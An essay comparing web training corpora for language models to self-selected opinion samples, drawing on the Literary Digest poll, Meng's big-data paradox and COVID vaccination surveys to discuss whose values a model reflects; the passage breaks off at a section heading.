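# Web text as a nonprobability sample of human values

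## Background: samples, polls and training text

A language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of text that usually comes mostly from the public web. The model learns opinions along with grammar and facts, so its answers about immigration, or what children owe their parents, are closer to the views of some groups than of others. Which groups depends partly on who wrote the corpus, and nobody chose those writers to represent any population. Survey statisticians call data of this kind a nonprobability sample. They have worked with such samples for about a century and have made some famous mistakes with them.

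### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The Literary Digest, an American weekly magazine, had run postal polls on presidential elections since 1916 and had predicted the winner every time. In 1936 it mailed about ten million postcard ballots. Most of the names came from telephone directories and car registration lists, the rest from sources such as club rosters and city directories. Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16* puts the number of replies at 2,376,523. Based on these, the magazine gave Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, 54 percent of the vote and President Franklin Roosevelt 41. Many accounts give Landon 57 percent, but that is his share when only the two main candidates are counted, as Chance, Kerr and Palmer explain in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. Roosevelt won with 61 percent of the vote. He won the electoral vote 523 to 8, according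 to the National Archives' *1936 Electoral College Results*.

The 1936 Literary Digest poll underestimated Roosevelt's vote mainly because Landon's supporters were more likely to reply. The error is usually attributed to the mailing list, on the grounds that people with telephones and cars in the Depression were well-off and voted Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this using a May 1937 survey in which George Gallup's polling organisation asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a Digest ballot and whether they had returned it. After adjusting the survey to match known totals, Lusinchi found that telephone and car owners, taken together, had favoured Roosevelt. People on the mailing list had also favoured him, giving him 56.6 percent of the two-candidate vote. He won 62.5 percent in the election but 42.9 percent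 of the returned ballots. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error. The other 13.7 points come from differences in who replied. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters did, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. They depend on 764 people who remembered getting a ballot, and far more of them said they had returned it than could have done so. Lusinchi also had to assume that the people who did not reply needed the same correction as those who did. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier analyzed the same survey and attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the missing replies. Both analyses found that the Digest would have picked the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had returned it.

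The Digest's 2.4 million replies did not make its poll accurate, because a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. A random sample of that size would almost never miss by even a tenth of a percentage point. But if one side's supporters are more likely to reply, they will be overrepresented in the second million replies as much as in the first. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, written for the American association of pollsters, that the bias "is not a function of the sample size". The Digest's own results were evidence of this. Lusinchi notes that it had polled between a third and all of the registered voters in Chicago and two Pennsylvania cities, and that the results there looked just like the national ones.

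The earlier successes had been partly luck. Chance and colleagues compared the magazine's figures with the official returns state by state and found that the magazine had overstated the Republican share by about 5 points on average in 1924 and 7 in 1928. Republicans won both elections comfortably, so the magazine still predicted the winner. It did not correct for this error in 1936. In the article that History Matters reproduces in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, the magazine described its totals as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted", which it considered a strength.

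### What pollsters call these things

The *target population* is the set of people whose opinions an estimate is supposed to reflect. For the Digest, it was everyone who would vote that November, about 45.6 million people. The *sampling frame* is the list from which a survey draws its sample, here the ten million names. *Coverage error* arises when part of the target population could not have entered the sample, as with voters who appeared on none of the magazine's lists. *Nonresponse* occurs when people the pollster invited do not answer. *Self-selection* is broader and means that inclusion depends on people's own choice to take part. It biases the estimate when that choice is related to the opinion being measured, as it was in 1936, when opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal seized on the postcard as a chance to complain.

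*Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines a *probability sample* as one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pollsters can use these chances to correct the sample, for example by counting a person twice if they had half the usual chance of selection, and to calculate a margin of error. In a *nonprobability sample*, the chances are unknown and may be zero for some people. Such a sample can still give the right answer. Gallup called the 1936 election correctly using quota sampling, a nonprobability method in which interviewers looked for set numbers of people of various kinds. In 1948, Gallup and the two other leading pollsters used quotas again, and all three named the wrong winner. Gallup switched to probability samples soon afterwards, and others followed.

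Some prominent American political polls now get replies from only one or two percent of the people they contact. Bailey and Brick describe a poll by the Pew Research Center, a respected polling organisation, that contacted people at random but still ended up with a share of young people ten percentage points too low. Pew at least had a record of whom it had tried to reach, whereas an opt-in panel, whose members sign up through websites and often answer for small payments, has none. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) points out that coverage error and nonresponse then can't be separated, because without a frame nobody can tell whether a missing person declined or never had the chance to take part. Baker and colleagues prefer the term "exclusion bias" for such samples, since the vast majority of the population usually had no chance of being included. Pollsters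 try to correct the imbalance by weighting each group to match its share of the population.

Web text is more like an opt-in panel than the Literary Digest's postcard poll, because no one has a list of the people who could have written something but did not.

### How a corpus becomes a model

Developers begin with a program called a crawler, which visits web pages, saves their text, follows their links and repeats. It cannot save text that is behind a login, in a private message or on paper, or anything that nobody wrote down. Developers then filter out duplicates, spam, pages in unwanted languages, and pages that some rule or scoring program rates as poor, which removes much of the collected text. They usually add books, computer code and other collections, and decide how much of the training text will come from each source.

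Next comes *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The quantity that training pushes down, called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A confident wrong guess costs a great deal and a confident right one almost nothing. Suppose that a certain sentence about the death penalty appears in the corpus many times, ending in "wrong" in 60 percent of cases and in "just" in the other 40. For that sentence the loss is lowest when the model gives the two endings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. So pretraining does estimate proportions, after a fashion. They are proportions of occurrences in text,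 and the sum runs over tokens, with no term in it for people.

The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example answers, have human raters or other models choose the better of two replies, and reward it for succeeding at tasks. Human raters answer questions about their preferences, so this stage includes something like a survey, though the respondents are mostly hired workers.

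No standard step in this sequence identifies who wrote a text or weights authors to match their share of a population. Developers do weight their sources, but to make the model more capable. For example, a developer may count an encyclopedia several times because its prose is reliable, regardless of who edits it.

### The two side by side

| Stage | Opinion poll | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The people the poll is about, such as the voters of 1936 | The people whose opinions the model is supposed to reflect, if anyone has said who they are |
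| Frame | The list or panel from which the pollster takes names | The part of the web that crawlers can reach |
| Those who take part | Respondents who reply | Authors who write in public |
| What they supply | Answers to a fixed question | Documents on subjects of their own choosing |
| Result | An estimated percentage | The model's answers when someone puts a question to it |

Other writers have drawn parts of this comparison. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), on the use of language models in social research, likens the sparse coverage of rural people and speakers of minority languages in training data to the old problem of a bad sampling frame. Baker and colleagues, who are survey researchers, were more cautious. They classed text scraped from blogs and social networks as "inference without sampling" and declined to evaluate it seriously because it fell outside any sampling framework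 they could define. Their description of such data still fits. The unit of analysis is a comment, not a person, and analysts generally don't connect the comment to the characteristics of whoever posted it.

Web text differs from poll responses because nobody asked its writers a question. In a poll, a person with no view on a subject can say so, and the pollster counts the reply. Online, the same person writes nothing, so the text on that subject comes from people who care about it. A sentence that expresses an opinion may also not reflect what its writer thinks. It may be a quotation, a line of dialogue in a novel, a joke or an advertisement, and some pages have no human author.

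The counting also differs between polls and corpora. The Digest counted each card as one vote, and a pollster who found that one respondent had sent in many thousands of ballots would throw them out. In a corpus, someone who posts forty comments a day for ten years may appear about 146,000 times as often as someone who reviewed a restaurant once. The ratio grows if other sites copy the comments and the filters miss the copies.

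A poll produces an average, whereas a model's output depends on the text that comes before it. A base model given the opening of a sermon will continue the sermon, and it will express different opinions if given the opening of a student manifesto. The model contains no single percentage that researchers can look up, so they have to fix a question and its wording, collect many answers, and record the share that falls on each option. These shares are the model's *opinion distribution* for that question. By the time researchers collect the answers, post-training may have moved them far from anything in the corpus. The model may also represent a group with little text quite well when the prompt names that group, but badly when the prompt names no group.

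The upper half of the table still applies to both postcards and web pages. In each case, only some people had a chance to put their opinions into the data, and those who used that chance may think differently from those who had it but stayed silent.

### Survey methods for labels and feedback

In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argued that developers should borrow from survey methodology when they collect training data. They focused mainly on labels, the judgments that paid workers attach to examples (such as whether a post is hateful), and on the human feedback used in post-training. They observed that a labelling task is much like a web survey and can go wrong in the same ways. Workers skim, get tired, and let one item influence how they judge the next. They describe an experiment by Kern and colleagues in which some workers judged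 hate speech and offensive language on a single screen and others judged each on a separate screen. Workers with separate screens reported more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures.

The paper's discussion of who labels the data is the part most relevant to web text. Of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, 22 percent were Filipino and 22 percent were Bangladeshi. According to the paper, the makeup of the workforce matters when the traits that lead people to take the work also affect the labels they give. A keen cyclist, for example, may be more likely than most people to agree to label photographs of blocked bike lanes, and also more likely to see a violation in them.

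Eckman and colleagues proposed three remedies. Developers could recruit a wider range of labellers. They could also use training and clearer examples to reduce the influence of labellers' backgrounds, though pollsters would never want this because surveys are meant to capture differences between respondents. Or they could weight the labels so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Eckman and colleagues left testing the weighting to future work and warned that it helps only if someone has recorded the relevant traits. In a footnote, they deferred the question of which population the labels should represent.

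Survey methods are easier to apply to labels than to web text. A firm that hires labellers can ask their age and country, show all of them the same item and limit how many items each one judges, but it can do none of this for the people whose writing is in a web crawl. It can seek out text from missing groups, a rough equivalent of wider recruitment, provided those groups have written some. Weighting is harder to apply to web text because most pages have no reliable record of who wrote them.

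### Opinions and values

Here, an *opinion* is the answer a person gives, or would give, to a particular question at a particular time, such as whether the government should raise the fuel tax. A *value* is a more general and usually longer-lasting standard, such as fairness or personal liberty, that a person applies to many different questions. People with different values can easily hold the same opinion. One person might oppose the increase because it would fall hardest on poor drivers, and another because the state already takes too much, but a poll would record the same "no" for both.

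Most of the evidence about language models concerns stated opinions, largely because polls exist to compare them with. These opinions are less firm than poll percentages suggest. Eckman and colleagues point out that people often have no settled view and form one on the spot, influenced by the question's wording and the questions before it. People who write in public also have an audience in mind and may overstate or understate what they believe. A model could therefore match a population's poll answers on fuel tax and many other issues without weighing fairness against liberty as those people do.

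## Which population a corpus could represent, and whether it should

A sample is biased only relative to a target population. Suppose that 70 percent of the people who wrote a collection of forum posts are under 40, and that rent control is favoured by 60 percent of people under 40 and 40 percent of older people. If the writers think like others their age, 54 percent of them favour it. In a country where 40 percent of adults are under 40, the true figure is 48 percent, so the forum would wrongly suggest that most adults favour rent control. But if a company trains a model on those posts, and 70 percent of the model's users are under 40, then 54 percent is the right figure for the users.

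### Candidate populations

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) calls the question of whose views count *standing*. Pollsters usually give standing only to adults, which leaves out the roughly one quarter of living people who are under 15. A country's citizens are a natural target population for a model that their government commissions, but less so for one that people use in a hundred countries. A company might choose its users, since it has to please them.

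A system also affects people who don't use it. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its habits from its passengers, who would like to arrive sooner even though this creates extra pollution for everyone else. Baum cites Mersky and Samaras, who found that a self-driving car's energy use per mile can vary by 13 percent depending on how its makers program it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that a system should respond to the needs of both users and society.

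Past and future people are harder to include. The dead wrote many of the books in training corpora, so they influence a model's opinions even though no poll would include them. People not yet born could vastly outnumber the living, but they have written nothing, so someone would have to guess their views. Baum adds that developers can't leave such questions to the procedure itself, because any vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. American women, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

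Researchers often don't state their target population. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways and found that many did not properly define the population whose judgments mattered. The survey methodologist Stephanie Eckman (2025), in *High Quality Training Data for AI Models*, listed "What population do we weight to?" among the questions that still need research.

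### What linguists meant by a representative corpus

Linguists faced this problem long before language models, when they built collections of text for dictionaries and grammars. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in corpus design*, called a sample representative to the degree that it covers all the variation in its population, which here consists of texts. A compiler has to decide which texts belong to that population and what categories they fall into before deciding how to draw the sample.

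Biber's examples include the Brown corpus, which aimed to represent all English texts published in the United States in 1961. Its compilers used the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, as their sampling frame. They divided the texts into fifteen categories, such as press reports and academic prose, and apparently drew at random within each. This was much closer to a probability sample than any web crawl is. Biber warned that if compilers don't define the population before collecting texts, nobody can evaluate the corpus, because nobody knows what it should represent.

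A corpus could meet Biber's standard and still be a poor guide to public opinion. The standard concerns whether a corpus covers every kind of writing, as a dictionary-maker needs, but one side of a dispute can still supply most of the text. Linguists disagreed about the idea even for studying language. Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, criticised Biber's proposal, and Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, considered representativeness an unsteady notion that corpus builders could not avoid.

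### People, documents or tokens

A poll samples people, but language has no obvious unit to sample, as *Corpus design criteria* (Atkins, Clear and Ostler, 1992) points out. The choice of unit can reverse a result. Suppose 90 villagers each post one 50-word comment against a new bypass, while ten supporters each publish five 1,000-word articles in favour of it. Then 90% of the people oppose the bypass, but its supporters wrote about 92% of the words.

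| What counts as one vote | For the bypass | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| A document | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| A word | 50,000 | 4,500 | 92% |

The ordinary pretraining loss weights every token equally, so it gives a result close to the last row. That weighting is sensible for teaching a model English or chemistry, since long articles contain more of both, but it makes little sense for measuring opinion, because a person's opinion shouldn't count more when they write more about it.

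Atkins and colleagues also distinguished the language people produce from the language they receive. A corpus of what people read would give "tremendous weight" to the few writers with large audiences. A corpus of what people produce would need letters and private conversation, since many people rarely write anything long. Compilers can't collect a representative sample of everything people produce, so Atkins and colleagues advised judging texts by both production and reception. A popular columnist's large audience doesn't show that readers share the columnist's opinions, though they may.

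### Scoring a sample against the world

Once a developer has chosen a population of people, it is possible to calculate how far a sample's makeup departs from it. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, proposed the score

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is group i's share of the sample and qᵢ is its share of the target population. The sum is halved because every excess in one group is matched by a shortage in others. A score of 1 means that all the shares match, and a score of 0 means that the sample contains nobody from any group in the population. For the forum in the rent-control example, the score against the country is 1 − ½(|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.7. Against the model's users it is 1.

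Hadfield and Konya applied the index to Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI that reaches about 1,000 people per wave in some 60 countries. They divided the world into 2,699 groups by country, gender and age. The survey averaged 0.342 over seven waves, so about 66 percent of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the world's population. Even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79, because there are more groups than respondents. The survey scored 0.99 on gender alone. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study with about 57,600 respondents per wave, averaged only 0.195, largely because each wave covered about 40 countries.

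The index counts each person equally, which Hadfield and Konya call a normative choice. Researchers surveying people about adapting to climate change might instead give more weight to the countries most at risk. A high score doesn't guarantee that the sample's opinions match the population's, since the people sampled within a group may be unusual members of it. Hadfield and Konya suggest using the index to audit training data, but this requires knowing which group each writer belongs to, and most web pages don't include that information.

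### Averages, distributions and group views

The next choice is which feature of the population to reproduce. The average is the simplest and often the least informative. If 45 percent of people strongly favour a policy, 45 percent strongly oppose it and 10 percent are neutral, the average position is neutral, although only 10 percent of people hold that view. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the same point about moral questions, where a single moderate answer can hide groups of people with incompatible values.

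Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed a target that keeps the clusters. A model has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population G if, for a given prompt x, it is as likely to give each response y as that population is:

P(y | x, model) = P(y | x, G).

In the policy example, 45 percent of the model's answers would favour the policy, 45 percent would oppose it and the rest would be neutral. Researchers could use such a model to try out survey questions or simulate a population. They have compared existing models with polls to measure how far the models fall short of this standard.

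Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged several limits. A harmful opinion would appear as often as people hold it, unless developers first ruled some answers out. For many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer, and for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, it is unclear who the target population should be. People who want advice face another problem, because someone who asks once gets only one answer drawn from the distribution. If opinion is split 70 to 30, three users in ten will get the minority view and may not learn that another exists.

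Two other targets in the same paper avoid this lottery. Under *steerable pluralism*, a model gives a particular group's views when asked for them, though it may reduce the group to a stereotype. Under *Overton pluralism*, named after the range of ideas the public considers acceptable, a model presents all the reasonable answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to do this within a single system. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a list of views doesn't show how many people hold each one, so a model could pass an Overton test with very little information about public opinion.

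### Arguments for mirroring public opinion

The main argument for representation is about legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that because reasonable people disagree about values, developers can't justify a model's values by showing that they are correct. If the people affected have a say in choosing the values, the choice has a political justification instead. Without that justification, an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user may be imposing its developer's ethics. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) raises the related danger that a small group could fix the values of a very powerful system for everyone.

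Steingrüber and Baum see problems with each step of this argument. An assistant's refusal to buy meat is coercive only if the user can't easily buy it some other way, so letting users choose among differently designed assistants would remove much of the problem. Democratic procedures also rest on values, such as the equality of votes, that some participants may reject. What everyone can accept may be too little to guide a model.

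A second reason to count each person once, rather than count tokens, is fairness. People who write little online still have to live with models shaped by other people's writing, but counting tokens gives them less weight than people who write a lot.

These arguments are a stronger case for asking people than for copying text. A person who complained online about a landlord in 2011 wasn't taking part in a decision about an AI system. Even a corpus that matched the world's opinions perfectly would lack the consent that gives a vote its authority. A poll comes closer to that consent, since its respondents at least know they are answering a question, and a vote or a citizens' assembly on a model's rules comes closer still.

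### Arguments against mirroring it

Popular opinion can be wrong. Some defenders of majorities appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about groups choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If each of 101 people independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and that a panel of experts could appeal to it too. Writers who copy one another violate the assumption that people judge independently.

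Many questions, such as the age of the Earth, have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A model that gave each answer as often as the public does would mislead a fixed share of the people who asked. On moral questions, a majority may support a policy that places serious burdens on a minority.

Most people may also want something that they could not justify, even to themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues against treating all preferences and statements of value as equally valid. It would count values that people arrived at by grappling with moral situations, or that they accept as justifying action. This test is hard to apply to web text, because people can write the same sentence out of considered conviction or passing irritation.

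People also have a reason to tamper with whatever a model mirrors. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* discusses ways to do this. Flooding the web with text would be among the cheapest.

Most of these objections apply much less to a model that describes public opinion than to one that adopts it. A model can report that 60 percent of a country's adults support the death penalty without endorsing that view. Accurate information about opinion is equally useful to people who agree with the majority and to people who think it is wrong.

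### The statistical objections

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) object to fitting a model to observed human behaviour before its release. They would rather developers train it on stated axioms, or examine and adjust it afterwards. Some of their arguments are stronger than others.

Rodemann and colleagues begin with human-centredness. A system that learns from people may miss whatever people overlook, and they point out that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, surpassed a version trained on them. But the rules of Go determine who won, while no such rule settles what children owe their parents, and on that subject human views are what the system needs to learn. Rodemann and colleagues concede that their own alternatives don't fully escape this bias.

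A related argument comes from physics, where observers can only see a universe that allows observers to exist. A human sample is biased if the population of interest includes more than humans. If the population includes only humans, the model may not generalise beyond them. A developer can accept that limit and claim to represent only a stated human population.

The survey errors are the strongest part of the case for anyone concerned with web text. They include coverage error, nonresponse and some respondents' habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes, and none of these shrinks as the sample grows. But they are objections to bad measurement more than to measurement itself. Rodemann and colleagues agree that statisticians have sound remedies for many of these errors, though they class the assumptions about the population that the remedies need as prescriptive. The two sides are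 therefore closer here than the paper's title suggests.

They also warn about *selective inference*, which arises when developers use the same observations both to choose a target and to fit the model to it. Fresh data solves this but costs money to collect. Another concern is *reflexivity*, in which people change their views after talking to models, so the target changes too. Developers can track this by dating their surveys and repeating them. Models guided by written principles also influence users, and without surveys nobody would notice the change.

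Whether confounding matters depends on the use. If race and occupation are correlated in the data, a model may use one to predict the other and discriminate against job applicants. But a pollster can estimate how many people hold an opinion without knowing what caused it.

One objection is that people sometimes prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even though they agree that this makes no sense. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a method that prevents such cycles by asking about some pairs and deducing the rest. It is a good method, but it still begins by asking people what they prefer.

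A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants a single best answer, but not for one who wants to reproduce the shares of opinion, which requires no collective ranking. Written principles don't avoid the problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests treating the principles as voters that rank a model's possible outputs, and their rankings can produce cycles too.

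Finally, Rodemann and colleagues object that fitting a model to human choices makes it more opaque, because its biases become mixed with everything else it has learned. That is true of much current training. But a survey used as a target can be quite transparent if the developer publishes its questions, sample and weights.

Their own experiment shows how hard it is to avoid relying on people's observed preferences. They compared two ways of choosing words from the same model's predictions. One scored better on resemblance to human writing, and the other on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human judges found the second more coherent by 66 percent to 34. This is evidence that imitating people's writing doesn't always produce what people want, but the finding itself depended on observing the judges' preferences.

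### Writing values down

The main alternative to sampling values is to write them down, as some developers already do in constitutions for their models. People can read and criticize written principles, and the principles don't change when someone floods a forum with posts. They can also protect a minority against a majority.

Principles leave much undecided, however. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tired user asking for health advice. The reply should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety. Each principle is reasonable, but people who rank them differently will choose different replies. Buyl and colleagues also examined two collections of human judgments used to make models safer, and found that the judges had wide latitude and often used it arbitrarily. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi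 (2026) concludes that following principles always involves interpretation, which often shows only in a model's responses once it is in use.

Someone also has to choose the principles, which again raises the question of standing. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts and the public may both need to take part, at least for some uses. For example, experts could rule out factual errors and serious harms, and a survey of a stated population could show which of the remaining principles people put first when two conflict.

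## Why a very large self-selected sample can still mislead

A web corpus with millions of writers can still give an inaccurate picture of opinion, as the Literary Digest's 2.4 million replies did. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error in a self-selected sample. With a small change, the formula also covers text.

### Meng's identity

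Each person in a population of N people has a number G, which is 1 if the person favours some policy and 0 if not. The average of G over the population is the true level of support. Each person also has a number R, which is 1 if a poll recorded their opinion and 0 if not. The average of R over the population is f, the fraction of people whose opinions the poll recorded.

The sample mean is the sum of R × G divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by N turns them into averages, so

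sample mean − population mean = mean(RG)/f − mean(G) = [mean(RG) − f × mean(G)] / f.

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which is positive when supporters are more likely than opponents to get into the sample. A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both of their standard deviations. Call the correlation ρ and the standard deviation of G, which measures the spread of opinion, σ. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Therefore

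error = ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. The derivation uses only algebra, so the result holds for any sample average, however people entered the sample.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, half of whom want a tram line, and 100 of the adults write about it online, 60 in favour and 40 against. The posts overstate support by 10 percentage points. This error equals ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between supporting the line and writing about it, f is the share of adults who write, and σ is the standard deviation of support. Here f is 0.1, which makes the square root 3, and σ is 0.5, so ρ must be about 0.067. The correlation is this size because 12 percent of supporters write, compared with 8 percent of opponents.

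A correlation of 0.067 would usually count as negligible, but ρ stays small when few people take part, because R is then 0 for nearly everyone, whatever they think. Meng calculates that if 1 percent of an evenly split population responds, ρ can't exceed about 0.1 even when every respondent is on the same side.

Random sampling makes ρ far smaller still, typically about 1/√N, or about 0.00008 for the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 American presidential election. Meng compares this to tasting well-stirred soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size. Random selection works this way for every question at once, including traits that nobody thought to measure. When people choose whether to take part, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows.

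### How many people a big sample is worth

The *effective sample size* is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average error as the data in hand. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m, as long as m is a small part of the population. Squaring Meng's identity gives ρ² × ((1−f)/f) × σ² for the self-selected sample. Setting the two equal and solving for m, σ² cancels and leaves

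effective sample size ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ².

For the tram posts this comes to 25, so the 100 writers give an estimate as accurate as one from 25 people chosen at random. The number of respondents matters only as a share of the population. If half of a population responds and ρ is 0.05, the estimate is as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 people. This would be true even if the respondents were half of the Americans eligible to vote in 2016, or about 115 million people.

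Meng applied the formula to that year's polls, assuming as a rough guess that all the polls of the final weeks together had reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To estimate ρ, Meng compared each state's results with the answers of confirmed voters in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. For support for Donald Trump, ρ averaged about −0.005. The effective sample size is then 0.01/0.99 × 1/0.000025, or about 400.

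In an evenly split electorate, that value of ρ means that 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answer pollsters, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. The polls would put Trump at 47.5 percent instead of 50. An error of 2.5 points is ordinary for a poll, but the usual formula gives a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point for 2.3 million answers, compared with 5 points for 400.

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* that the margins of error pollsters report cover only the error from random sampling, so adding respondents of the same kind only shrinks the margin around the wrong number. In the survey Meng used, the unadjusted 95 percent intervals for Trump's vote contained the true result in only 3 of 51 places (the states and Washington,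 D.C.), and those three had few voters.

The same arithmetic applies to the 1936 Literary Digest poll. About 5 percent of voters replied, and the poll's error of 19.6 points implies a ρ of about −0.095, so its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of six people.

Size does help once the data cover most of a population. Meng compares a survey sent to 1 percent of a population, 60 percent of whom respond, with a self-reported dataset that covers 80 percent of the population. The large dataset is more accurate unless its ρ is at least 26 times the survey's. If it covers only half the population, the threshold falls to 13. A corpus could benefit in this way only if most of its target population had written part of it.

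### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Pollsters can rarely check their results against the true answer except after an election, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

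| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households with contact details on file | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4 points too high |

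Allowing for a 5 percent error in the CDC's count, the Facebook survey was 14 to 20 points too high and the Household Pulse 11 to 17. Over the whole study, the small survey's 95 percent intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and had almost no chance of containing the official figure.

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. A rough check gives a similar result for May, when the survey's error was 17 points. With a standard deviation of about 0.49, a random sample of about eight people would typically have an error that large.

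Bradley and colleagues could explain only part of the error. The Facebook survey's organisers adjusted for age and gender but not for education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, but its estimate was still far too high. When the researchers re-adjusted one wave of the small survey using only age and gender, it overstated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey that week overstated it by 11. Most of the difference between the two therefore came from who they had recruited. Small surveys were not always accurate either, as two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the official figure.

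Surveys overstated vaccination in other countries too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) examined the Facebook survey in India, which collected about 25,000 responses a week. Men made up 84 percent of respondents but 52 percent of Indian adults, and 74 percent of respondents had been to college, compared with 13 percent of adults. The survey overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, which made its weekly sample about as accurate as a simple random sample of two people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people, chosen by probability sampling, overstated it by 14 points and was about as accurate as a simple random sample of nine. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 points among 34 German surveys, most of which overstated vaccination.

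### Levels, rankings and trends

The Facebook survey's designers objected to this verdict. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an early version of the American study, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) wrote that they had built the survey to detect local outbreaks and follow trends, which required many answers from each area. They estimated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021 and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. So the same answers could match a random sample of fewer than ten people for estimating the national rate and one of thousands for ranking the states.

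Bradley and colleagues responded in the published paper that the survey had got changes wrong too, since its estimates rose faster than the official count. A simple model from Reinhart and Tibshirani shows how both sides can be right. In it, half the population is keen on vaccines and the other half is half as likely to have had a dose. The keen half is four times as likely to answer the survey, so it supplies 80 percent of the answers. If a share p of the keen half has had a dose, the true rate is 0.75p and the survey gives 0.9p. The survey is 3 points too high when p is 20 percent and 12 points too high when p is 80 percent, even though people's willingness to answer hasn't changed.

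In this model, the survey exaggerates every increase by a fifth but gets its direction and timing right. It would also rank the states correctly if the two halves behaved the same way in every state. In a preprint, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) put the American survey's median effective sample size at about 15 for the level of vaccination and about 10,000 for the week-to-week change.

Text may be a better guide to whether support for a policy is rising than to how many people support it, but only if the same kinds of people keep writing. If conservatives leave a forum for another site, the forum's posts will move left even if nobody has changed their mind.

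### From people to tokens

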